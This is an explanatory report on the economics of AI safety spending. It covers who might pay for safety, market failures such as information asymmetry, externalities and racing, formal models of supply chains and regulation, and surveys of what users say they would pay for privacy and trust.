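# Market Demand for Safety-Focused and Non-Commercial AI Research

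## Who might pay for AI safety, and what they would be buying

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm through malfunction, misuse by the people operating them, or behaviour their developers did not intend. Private companies build most of the leading systems and sell access to them, by subscription to individuals and by contract or metered use to other businesses. Safety work costs these companies money because it requires staff and computing time and delays releases. Customers can cover that cost through the price they pay, investors by accepting a lower return, donors through grants, and governments through taxes. Alongside these companies there is non-commercial AI research, meaning research or model-building whose funders expect no financial return.

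Whether anyone will pay depends heavily on what is for sale, because "AI safety" covers goods that benefit quite different people.

### Four things to buy

Some AI safety protects the customer who buys it, and a company can sell this buyer-protecting safety the way it sells speed or accuracy. It includes privacy, reliability and protection against hackers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a formal model of safety spending, gives the example of competing travel agencies that each offer customers an AI chatbot. If a traveller asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies are therefore willing to pay for a safer chatbot, either by training it further on their own data or by paying the model's provider to do so. The paper covers only everyday errors of this sort, not catastrophic risks.

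Public-protecting safety prevents harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Economists call this external harm, or a negative externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The user gets the image and the company gets its fee, while the person pictured is harmed.

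Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that since mid-2025 the company has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output useful for making biological weapons. On some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A customer who uses Claude to write software gets almost nothing for that 5% except a slightly lower chance of a man-made epidemic, a benefit everyone else gets too. Amodei says the expense cuts into Anthropic's margins and worries that rivals could save money by removing their own classifiers. He calls this a "classic negative externalities problem".

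A single feature can protect both the buyer and other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Good brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver who paid for them. Likewise, a more reliable AI system in a hospital or a power grid protects its owner and many other people.

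Safety research produces knowledge, such as a training method, a test for dangerous abilities, or an explanation of why a model misbehaves. Once published, this knowledge is what economists call a public good, because nobody can keep others from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the definition to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Whoever builds a good benchmark pays for it, while other research groups, regulators and corporate buyers all use the results, so private funders will pay for less of this work than society would want.

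*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) traces the reasoning to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1962 that private actors underinvest in inventions because others can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety research also tends to have large fixed costs that come before any benefit. Together, these two features are the usual argument for public research grants. A company that keeps a finding to itself has a private asset, and so some reason to fund the research, but nobody else's systems get any safer.

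Research or a model is non-commercial if its funder expects no commercial return, whatever the subject. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example. More than 100 experts contributed to it, the UK government's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, and anyone may read and reuse the text for free. Non-commercial work can also be unrelated to safety, such as a university's open model for a language with too few speakers to interest companies. Safety research that a company publishes to reassure its customers is commercial, although it may be just as useful.

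### The payers

Consumers buy subscriptions, and paying extra mostly gets them protection for themselves. But users don't always pay for their own AI assistants. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among people with paid plans, 79% of ChatGPT users paid out of their own pocket, compared with 28% of Microsoft Copilot users. Employers or schools paid for the other Copilot users. An employer has good reason to pay to keep company secrets from leaking, but much less reason to pay to stop itself from seeing employees' questions.

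Companies that build on AI models, like the travel agencies, pay to avoid losing customers or facing penalties. They can also buy AI assurance, which covers services that test, audit, certify or insure AI systems. Developers also pay, since they decide how much to spend on safety before a model goes on sale. Askell and colleagues write that a developer can hope to gain a product worth more to its buyers, a better reputation, and fewer lawsuits and regulatory penalties. They warn that these gains may not cover the cost, particularly if being first to market is worth a lot.

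Investors pay for safety only if they accept a lower return than their money could earn elsewhere. Anthropic, which filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that this status would lead some investors to pay less for a share than they would if profit were the only aim. The existing owners would bear the cost of that discount.

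If no discount appears, investors may value the purpose, or they may just not expect it to cost them anything. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) think the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, says the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly.

Investors care about risks to their own investment. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to would-be shareholders, devotes 69,800 words to risks, about 30% of its text. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that it presents job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes as risks to Anthropic, with no matching account of the harm its products could do to everyone else. Shareholders have a financial reason to prevent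 harm to the public only when that harm could lead to a lawsuit against the company or a new regulation.

Donors fund research or institutions that they think the world should have, and that everyone else gets too. They receive no product or financial return. An investor can later become a donor. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

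Governments pay both as customers and on behalf of their citizens. As customers, they buy AI systems for their own use, and that use can harm other people. Askell and colleagues mention software that estimates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, where bias is more likely to hurt the defendant than the purchaser. On behalf of their citizens, governments pay for things that no customer would buy, such as published research. They can also require a safeguard by law, in which case companies and their customers pay for it.

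### Measuring what a buyer would pay

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a product or one of its features. The actual price can be lower, and buyers have good reason to hide their true maximum. *PRISM-X* (2026) addressed this by asking people to bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI models. The researchers picked one model at random. Anyone whose bid for it at least matched the cost of providing the service would get access at that cost, and anyone who bid less would get nothing. The best bid was a person's true maximum, because the bid didn't affect the price, so bidding lower only risked missing a good deal and bidding higher risked overpaying.

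When a study involves no real purchase, it measures stated preference, which is what people say they would choose or pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that the median amount people said they would pay for AI agents was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, but trust did not reliably predict how much. If that pattern holds for real sales, a company that earns trust may win more customers without being able to charge each of them more.

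A discrete choice experiment is a more indirect way of asking. Researchers have people choose between product descriptions whose features and prices vary at random, then work out from the choices how much money each feature is worth to them. Zou offered pairs of imaginary AI plans and found that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. Because the plans were imaginary, this is still stated preference. Revealed preference comes from actual purchases, such as how many subscribers move to a more expensive plan once it offers that guarantee.

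### A safeguard that costs $3

Suppose an AI company can add a safeguard to its assistant that costs $3 per customer a month. Without it, each customer faces expected harm of $2 a month, say a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2,000. Each customer's use of the assistant also exposes other people to expected harm of $4 a month. The safeguard prevents all of this harm, so it is worth $6 to society, twice what it costs. But the customer would have to pay at least $3 to save $2, and declines. If the company installs the safeguard anyway and raises its price by $3, the customer can switch to a rival that hasn't.

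Now let the harm to the customer be $4 and leave everything else alone.

| Per customer, per month | Customer's harm is $2 | Customer's harm is $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented for the customer | $2 | $4 |
| Harm prevented for others | $4 | $4 |
| Value to society | $6 | $8 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $3 | $3 |
| Customer's gain at cost price | –$1 | +$1 |
| Does it sell? | No | Yes |

The company can sell the safeguard at any price between $3 and $4. The harm to others is the same in both columns and affects neither decision. In the second column, outsiders are protected without paying.

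In the first column, the customer is only $1 short and outsiders stand to lose $4, but the outsiders won't make up the difference because their losses are scattered. With a million customers, the shortfall is $1 million a month, or one cent each if the harm is spread over 100 million people. Nobody will seek out an AI company to contribute one cent, especially since the safeguard is a public good for outsiders, protecting them whether or not they contribute.

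Concern for others could also close the gap. Customers who count a dollar of harm to a stranger as 25 cents of harm to themselves would value the safeguard at $3, the $2 it saves them plus a quarter of the $4 it saves others. Anyone who gives strangers more weight than that would buy it at cost. How many such customers exist is an empirical question.

In practice, the seller usually knows the quality of the product and the buyer does not. The discussion so far has set aside this information asymmetry by assuming that the customer knows exactly what the safeguard does. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot check for themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that outsiders often know none of this.

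Doubt alone can prevent the sale in the second column. A customer who thinks the safeguard has a 50% chance of working as advertised will value it at $2 instead of $4, and won't buy. Reliable information is therefore itself worth money. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label that revealed which AI systems had poor data security.

### Wanting safe AI and buying it

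People can sincerely want a world with safe AI even if there is no market for it. A market requires enough buyers who will pay enough extra to cover the cost of providing it. If the "others" in the $2 case are the company's other customers and everyone has the safeguard, each person pays $3 and avoids $6 of harm, $2 from their own use and $4 from other people's. All of them would do well to vote for a law requiring it. But each would skip it if left to decide alone, because paying $3 would remove only $2 of the harm that person faces. Voters' wish for safety rules is therefore good evidence that people want safe AI, but poor evidence that there is a market for it.

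Evidence for a market has to come from prices, sales, customers switching suppliers, and bids that people may have to honour. Stated willingness to pay is weaker evidence than these but stronger than expressed concern, because respondents name a price but don't have to pay it. Zou asked about both attitudes and past purchases. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, and 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Users can be sincerely concerned without having bought such a plan, since roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trains its models on their conversations, and some forms of protection, such as deleting the chat history, don't require one. Still, a company that forecast sales of a privacy plan from the 80% figure would probably overestimate them.

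Travel agencies that pay for a more careful chatbot are a market for safety, even if the public has no opinion about AI. But their spending is evidence of demand only for safety that protects the buyer, since the same agencies have no commercial reason to pay for a bioweapons classifier.

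## What economic theory predicts about private spending on safety

Economists start from an ideal case in which the market provides the right amount of safety. Buyers know exactly how dangerous each product is, and each product can hurt only its buyer. Suppose an AI assistant exposes each customer to $10 of expected harm a month. One round of testing costs $1 per customer and removes $5 of the harm, a second costs another $1 and removes $2, and a final round costs $1 and removes 60 cents. Customers will pay for the first two rounds but not the third, and a company that skipped either of the first two would lose customers to a competitor. So the company leaves $3 of harm in place. That is also the right amount for society, because preventing another 60 cents of harm would cost $1.

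Askell and colleagues begin from the same benchmark. Customers don't need the information in advance, since they can watch for accidents and then switch. Real AI markets fall short of the ideal in several ways, most of which push safety spending below the right level. But competition for customers can push it up, sometimes further than the companies would like.

### Buyers who cannot judge safety

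In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that defective used cars can drive good ones out of the market when sellers know which cars are defective and buyers don't. His "lemons" argument, named after American slang for defective cars, applies directly to AI vendors. Suppose a carefully tested system costs $80 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a careless one costs $30 and is worth $40. Both would sell if buyers could tell them apart. If they can't, and half the vendors are careful, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $70. Careful vendors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, even though their systems are worth $20 more to buyers than they cost to supply. Buyers then realise that only careless systems remain and won't pay more than $40.

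The outcome depends on the share of vendors that are careful. If two thirds are, the average value rises to $80 and careful vendors can stay in the market. But AI companies, unlike most owners of used cars, can change the quality of what they sell. A careful vendor could quietly drop the testing, cut its costs from $80 to $30 and keep charging $80. If enough vendors do this, the average value falls below $80 and the remaining careful vendors leave the market.

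Akerlof had trouble publishing the paper. One journal's reviewers objected that if he was right, nobody could trade anything. People do trade, because sellers can vouch for quality through means such as warranties, brand names and outside inspections. Economists have disagreed over whether even used cars fit the theory, and experimenters have tested it in laboratory markets using real money.

It is hard for AI developers to give buyers solid evidence that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer the safer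 model.

The seller may not know how safe its product is either. Askell and colleagues point out that even people who understand the technical details of a neural network can find its safety very hard to measure, and that an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it hides nothing. Akerlof's sellers, by contrast, know the quality of what they sell. Forcing an overconfident company to disclose what it knows would not help much until somebody pays for better ways to measure safety.

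### Harm to outsiders and research that rivals can copy

Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, but a company may still protect them to avoid a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI systems reducing people's trust in online sources, for which it would be hard to hold any one company responsible. They also mention harm to future generations, who cannot penalise a company today.

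Companies also have too little incentive to prevent very large harms, because they can't lose more than they own. A developer worth $10 billion might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, even if the courts take everything it owns. Its owners would turn down a $20 million safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Strict liability doesn't fix this, and Askell and colleagues note that the losses could be too large for an insurer as well.

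Research that rivals can copy benefits developers who did not pay for it. Suppose a new way of making models more reliable would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $6 million to each of four developers. Together they would gain $24 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. Each would rather wait for another to develop it. Askell and colleagues list free use of the front-runner's research among the advantages of entering a market late.

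### Racing

Safety testing delays a product's release, which is expensive if the first company to release gets most of the market. For example, two developers might compete for a market worth $100 million to whichever releases first. Thorough testing costs $10 million. Each developer has an even chance of winning if both test or neither does, but if only one skips testing, its chance rises to 70%. A developer that skips testing also expects to lose $15 million through accidents.

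If both developers run the safety tests, each can expect to make $40 million. A developer that skips the tests while its rival runs them can expect $55 million, and the rival only $20 million. If both skip them, each can expect $35 million. Skipping pays better whatever the rival does, so both skip, and each can expect $5 million less than if both had tested. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and a collective action problem, meaning that everybody would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. Such problems aren't always bad for the public, since a price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers. A race to the bottom on safety can hurt both the companies and their customers.

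Whether developers test depends heavily on the size of the head start they would gain by not testing. If skipping the tests raised a developer's chance of winning only to 52%, both developers would test. In AI, the first company can lock in customers and secure scarce data, hardware and researchers, but a later one can learn from the first company's mistakes. Askell and colleagues don't claim to know how large the advantage of being first is in AI, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

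According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), high fixed costs, low costs per additional user and network effects tend to create competitive pressure against safety spending, and the general-purpose AI market has all three. In markets that also strongly favour the first mover, taking risks tends to succeed and may become common among the firms that survive. But this is an inference from economic principles and studies of other fields, since direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the time.

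*Both eyes open* (2023) examines a model of AI companies that gain speed by skipping safety norms. Its "dilemma zone" is the range of conditions in which companies skip the norms although society would be better off if they followed them. The zone is larger when a disaster at any one company would hurt them all, although one might hope that this shared risk would make companies more careful. This is because disasters are more likely when the risk is shared. A careful company still bears the risk that the others create.

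### Reputation, lawsuits and regulators

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, write that market forces, liability law and regulation give AI companies reasons to be careful, but argue that each may be weaker in AI than in other industries.

Reputation can rescue the careful vendor in the lemons example. Suppose buyers trust it and pay the full $100, so that it earns $20 per customer each year. If it secretly drops the testing, it earns an extra $50 a year until buyers find out, and nothing after that. If buyers find out within a year, the vendor gains $50 and then loses $20 a year, so it should stay honest if it expects to be in business for another three years after that. If they take five years, it gains $250, and it would have to expect more than twelve further years in business for honesty to be more profitable.

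Reputation gives companies a strong incentive to prevent frequent, visible errors, such as a chatbot that keeps giving customers wrong answers. The incentive is weak when a flaw causes one disaster in ten years, or when the company might not exist in ten years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI startups, despite their high valuations, are under pressure to survive as well as to win, and that this pushes their precautions against rare disasters further below the efficient level.

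Liability is a more direct remedy for harm to outsiders. If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would weigh a stranger's loss as it weighs its own. In practice, the victim has to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues observe in their report that responsibility for an AI system is spread across the model developer, the application builder, the business that deploys it and the user. Outsiders also lack full information about how each of them managed the risk. Some experts still expect liability to be key to giving victims basic protection, and the report leaves open whether existing law is adequate.

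Regulators also need information, and without it they may be too strict or too lax. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, and that some AI systems cause problems faster than anyone can react, as when automated trading has set off stock-market crashes. Little regulation was aimed at AI when they wrote in 2019. Since then, the European Union has adopted its AI Act, and California has passed SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say in detail what effect such rules will have.

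Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but competition hasn't pushed their safety standards below what the public accepts. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised minimum safety standards in older industries. If so, AI companies' incentives to invest in safety differ from those in older industries only in degree, and they can change. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider an implausible worst case. Employees and founders who care about the effects of their products will generally push for more safety.

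### A supply chain in which safety pays

The racing argument treats safety as a cost that slows a company down. Tsoy models a market in which safety also saves money. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing client firms, like the travel agencies with their chatbots. The firms act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the access fee.
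3. Each client decides how much training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Accidents cost the clients money through lost reputation or penalties. A client's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its model. *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* sets how quickly training reduces them. If *β* is 0.5, a client has to quadruple the data to halve those costs.

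The client's own data counts in full towards *N*. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the client's business. *n* examples from the provider count as much as *n*^*ρ* from the client, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the provider count as much as 100 from the client. But the provider's examples help every client at once.

Safety training therefore enters the competition between clients as a cut in costs. For two clients, the output of each is

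output = (2 − *γ* − 2 × own cost + *γ* × rival's cost) ÷ ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*)),

and its profit, before paying for its training, is the market size times the square of that output. The symbol *γ* stands for substitutability, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones.

In this example, substitutability is 0.5, the market size is 1, the access fee is zero, and both clients start with a unit cost of 0.4. Each client then produces (1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 3.75 = 0.24 and earns a profit of 0.24² = 0.0576. The table shows one client's profit if it, its rival, or both cut their unit cost to 0.3 by making their chatbots safer.

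| Client's profit before training costs | Rival's cost stays at 0.4 | Rival's cost falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Client's cost stays at 0.4 | 0.0576 | 0.0514 |
| Client's cost falls to 0.3 | 0.0860 | 0.0784 |

When only one client cuts its cost, it gains 0.0284 and its rival loses 0.0062, so together they gain only 0.0222. Just over a fifth of the client's gain is money its rival used to make.

This is why clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose the training costs 0.025. A client that pays for it alone gains 0.0284 before the cost, so the training is profitable. If its rival has already done the training, doing the same raises the client's profit before the cost from 0.0514 to 0.0784, a gain of 0.027, which also exceeds the cost. Both therefore pay for the training, and each ends up with a profit of 0.0534, less than the 0.0576 it started with.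 The racing developers are in the same kind of trap, but here it produces more safety.

The clients' customers benefit as the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58. Their combined gain is 0.0312, far more than the 0.0084 that the two clients lose. Spending can therefore exceed the level that is best for the industry without exceeding the level that is best for society. In Tsoy's model, with substitutability at 0.5, clients spend more than is best for firms and customers combined only when there are at least eight clients.

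Clients compete harder for each other's customers when there are more of them. When a client cuts its costs slightly, a quarter of its gain comes from its rival if there are two clients, and three quarters comes from its rivals if there are ten. But each client also has a smaller business over which to spread the cost of training, so it trains less in absolute terms as the number of clients grows.

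With the same numbers, if the rival could copy the safer chatbot for free, a client that paid 0.025 for the training would gain only 0.0208, so it wouldn't do so. Yet the two clients together would gain 0.0416, well above the cost. Competition leads firms to spend heavily on safety improvements that they can keep to themselves, and too little on those that rivals can copy.

### Why the provider may spend too little

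In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider loses nothing when a client's chatbot misbehaves. It has a reason to invest in safety only because clients will pay a higher fee for a safer model, and bargaining gives it only part of their gain. Suppose another $100,000 of training would save ten clients $15,000 each. If the provider has equal bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it gets half of the $150,000 and loses $25,000 on the training, even though the clients' total savings exceed the training cost.

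The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to go ahead. But each bargains separately, and only after the provider has chosen its level of training, so none has a reason to pay more than its own share of the bargain requires.

Clients partly make up for the provider's restraint. Each client has a target for the total amount of training and adds whatever is missing. If the target is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 50, the client adds 50. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the client adds only 20, which saves the client money but leaves the chatbot no safer. The chatbot becomes safer only if the provider's contribution exceeds 100.

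While clients add their own training, costlier accidents lead them to spend more but don't change what the provider spends. The provider's spending then depends on how much client training it can replace and at what cost.

The provider doesn't always spend too little. If it does so much training that its clients do none, and those clients compete fiercely, they may pay so much for an advantage over one another that the provider spends more than would maximise the industry's profit.

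Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing legal liability from the clients to the provider, neither safety spending nor anyone's profit changes, because the provider raises its fees to match. This result assumes that the provider and its clients can bargain over training as well as fees. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and safety spending may fall too.

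All of this concerns everyday errors, not catastrophes, and harm to outsiders influences the firms only if it costs them reputation or penalties. The clients are identical, the language model changes their costs only modestly, and safety training never makes the model less useful. These assumptions suit travel agencies with chatbots much better than developers deciding whether to release a model that could help somebody build a weapon. (Tsoy also compares fines, audits and subsidies, which bear on what public money could add.)

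### When a weak rule backfires

Dividing safety work between companies can also make a well-meant regulation fail. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology for a particular use. The developer first raises safety from zero, and the specialist can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and in the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

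If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and nobody regulates them, each adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist must either reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The specialist stays and earns just 0.0049, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

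Before the rule, the developer had a reason not to do this, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25. Safety would have stopped at that level, and the developer would have earned 0.125. The rule guarantees the developer a reasonably safe product at the specialist's expense. The drop in safety is tiny in this example, but in the model's simplest form, whenever the two companies share revenue, some requirement slightly below the unregulated level makes the product less safe.

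Rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. A voluntary agreement wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75, earning 0.3125 and leaving the developer with 0.125. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation, since it lets each company trust the other to do its part.

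Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model as they do in Laufer and colleagues', because the company at the end of the chain responds differently. In Tsoy's model, clients fill the gap when the provider does less, so a requirement below their own target never affects them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer does, unless a rule forces it to add more. Which model is more realistic depends on whether businesses that build on AI make up for what their suppliers neglect. Doing so takes expertise and data, which a large bank is more likely to have than a small travel agency.

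### Higher standards for bigger companies

Reputation may also matter more to some companies than to others. A safety failure at a company with hundreds of millions of users makes the news, while the same failure at a startup may go unnoticed. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how this affects competition between an established company and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model. Each company chooses how to divide its training examples between those that teach the most useful answer and those that teach the safest one. Users pick whichever model performs best, and safety matters only because a company damages its reputation if it falls below a safety standard. The standard is stricter for the established company.

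The established company has to devote more of its data to safety, which makes its model less useful, so the newcomer can overtake it with less data. Even if the established company had unlimited data, the newcomer would need only a finite amount. Under one figure for how language models improve with data, the newcomer needs only about 68% more data each time the established company doubles its own, within a middle range. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs levels off.

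Newcomers can enter the market by being less safe, which is good for competition, but Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this leads to a race to the bottom on safety. Public scrutiny of the largest companies makes them more careful but also helps less careful companies take their customers. A newcomer's advantage shrinks as its safety standard approaches the established company's, so a regulator that exempts small companies from safety rules makes entry easier but reduces safety somewhat.

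The model covers only whether a newcomer can enter, not whether it would survive. It also assumes that users don't value safety for its own sake, whereas Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers do pay more, the established company could recover some of its safety spending through its prices, and the newcomer would have less opportunity to enter.

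## What people say they want and would pay

Economists can model customers as either willing or unwilling to pay extra for a safer product, and surveys are the cheapest way to check which is right. Surveys suggest that AI users would pay something to protect themselves, but provide very little evidence of what they would pay to protect anyone else.

### How choices become dollar values

In Zou's discrete choice experiment, each user made six choices, picking one of two imaginary AI plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in whether humans would review the user's conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Each choice came with a task the user used AI for in real life, and these tasks varied in sensitivity.

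To turn the choices into dollars, Zou used a standard statistical model called a conditional logit, which gives each plan a score. Every feature adds or removes a fixed number of points, and so does every dollar of price. The plan with the higher score wins more often:

share choosing plan A = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score)).

A computer finds the points that best reproduce people's choices. A feature's dollar value is the price rise that would exactly cancel its appeal. It equals the feature's points divided by the points a plan loses for each dollar added to its price.

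About 51% of users would choose a $30 plan without human review over a $20 plan with it. In Zou's data, each extra dollar lowers a plan's support by about one percentage point, which corresponds to roughly 0.04 points of score. The $30 plan loses 0.40 points for its higher price, but avoiding human review is worth $11.20 a month, or 0.45 points, so it scores slightly higher overall. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other two features.

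| Guarantee | Value per month | Main reason for the choice | Share choosing a $30 plan with it over a $20 plan without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% | 51% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% | 46% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% | 43% |

Price was the main reason for the remaining 38% of choices.

Even for the most valuable guarantee, nearly half of users would take the cheaper plan. The model also assigns all users the same values and treats the remaining differences as random, so a company can't use it to determine whether everyone cares moderately about human review or half of its customers care a lot and the other half not at all. Zou partly addressed this by splitting the data. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, and users who worried most about their data valued it at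 more than $15. A company might therefore earn more by selling the guarantee as an option than by adding $10 to everyone's bill.

Zou works for Profound, a marketing-data firm, and recruited the respondents through an online panel. Every feature in the experiment protects the buyer. The estimates exclude cases in which people wanted neither plan, so they describe users who would take some plan anyway.

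### Knowing what to worry about

Users' concern about privacy only weakly predicts what they do to protect it. Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, changing memory settings, signing out, and paying for a plan with better privacy. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps, and knowing whether the assistant's maker trains on conversations was associated with 0.34 more. All the factors in the analysis together explained only 18% of the variation between users.

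Zou concludes that the gap between concern and action is mainly a problem of information. Older users were about as concerned as younger ones but half as likely to know about training practices, and they took fewer steps. The causation could also run the other way, since people who look for a privacy setting are likely to learn the company's training policy in the process.

If Zou is right, customers who were told more would protect themselves more. That wouldn't necessarily increase sales, since a user who learns how to delete a chat history may see less reason to pay for a privacy plan.

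### Comparing the figures with the value of AI itself

Comparing $11.20 a month with what people think the whole product is worth helps test whether the figure is plausible. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then estimated how the share who accept rises with the amount.

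| Payment needed to give up AI for a month | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median | $3.39 | $11.48 |

The paper's text also gives $2.27 for the 2025 median. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In 2026, 12% of them turned down even $500. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high valuation.

Taken literally, the two surveys imply that the typical user would pay about as much to keep human reviewers out of an AI assistant as they would accept to give up all AI assistants. Zou's three guarantees total $20.63, nearly twice the median value of the assistants. This is hard to believe, especially since people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

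Part of the discrepancy comes from method. Zou's figures reflect the average influence of each feature among people who would take a plan, and they look small next to the mean of $124.50. Respondents in both surveys also knew that no real money was involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their answers, and Zou describes the dollar figures as relative valuations rather than market prices. The ranking, with human review well ahead of training, seems safer to rely on than the amounts.

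Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply the mean by 115 million US users and get a total value of $172 billion a year. An estimate of worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025 was only $14.2 billion. This gap doesn't show that users would pay more for safety, because the question was about losing all AI chatbots at once. Somebody who would need $124.50 to give up AI altogether might need only a few dollars to switch from one chatbot to another, so a company that raises its price to pay for safety risks losing customers to a competitor. The researchers found no significant difference between the valuations of people who use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

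### Whether to pay and how much

A reputation for safety might still bring in customers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that trust predicted whether people would pay for an AI agent, though not how much. The study asked 289 US adults with experience of AI to consider nine tasks each, such as booking travel or managing money, and say what they would pay for an agent to do each one. The median answer was $10 for a single use and $5 a month for a subscription. About 30% of the answers were zero, and one was $200,000, which makes the mean misleading.

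The researchers first analysed who would pay anything, and then how much those people would pay. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay for a subscription and 45% higher odds for a single use. If 70% of people would already pay for a subscription, 52% higher odds would raise that share to about 78%, and a company with a fixed subscription price would earn about 11% more.

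Unlike trust, expected savings predicted both whether people would pay and how much. Each extra point on the expected savings scale was associated with a monthly payment about 15% larger. Concern about privacy did not predict whether people would pay, but among those who would, the more concerned offered slightly more for a single use.

These are correlations, and enthusiasts may be more willing both to trust AI and to pay for it. Moreover, trust in this survey meant trust that the agent would complete the task, so the results are evidence about demand for reliability, which buyers have always paid for, and only indirectly about demand for broader safety.

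Marketing surveys tend to blur the distinction between demand for responsible AI and demand for accurate AI. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* describes a 2025 report on AI accountability and trust by the company Pearl, in which 61% of millennials and 42% of Gen Z said they would pay for AI if it meant better, more accurate answers. A company with no interest in responsibility would also sell them accuracy, so the result doesn't show that consumers will pay a premium for responsible AI.

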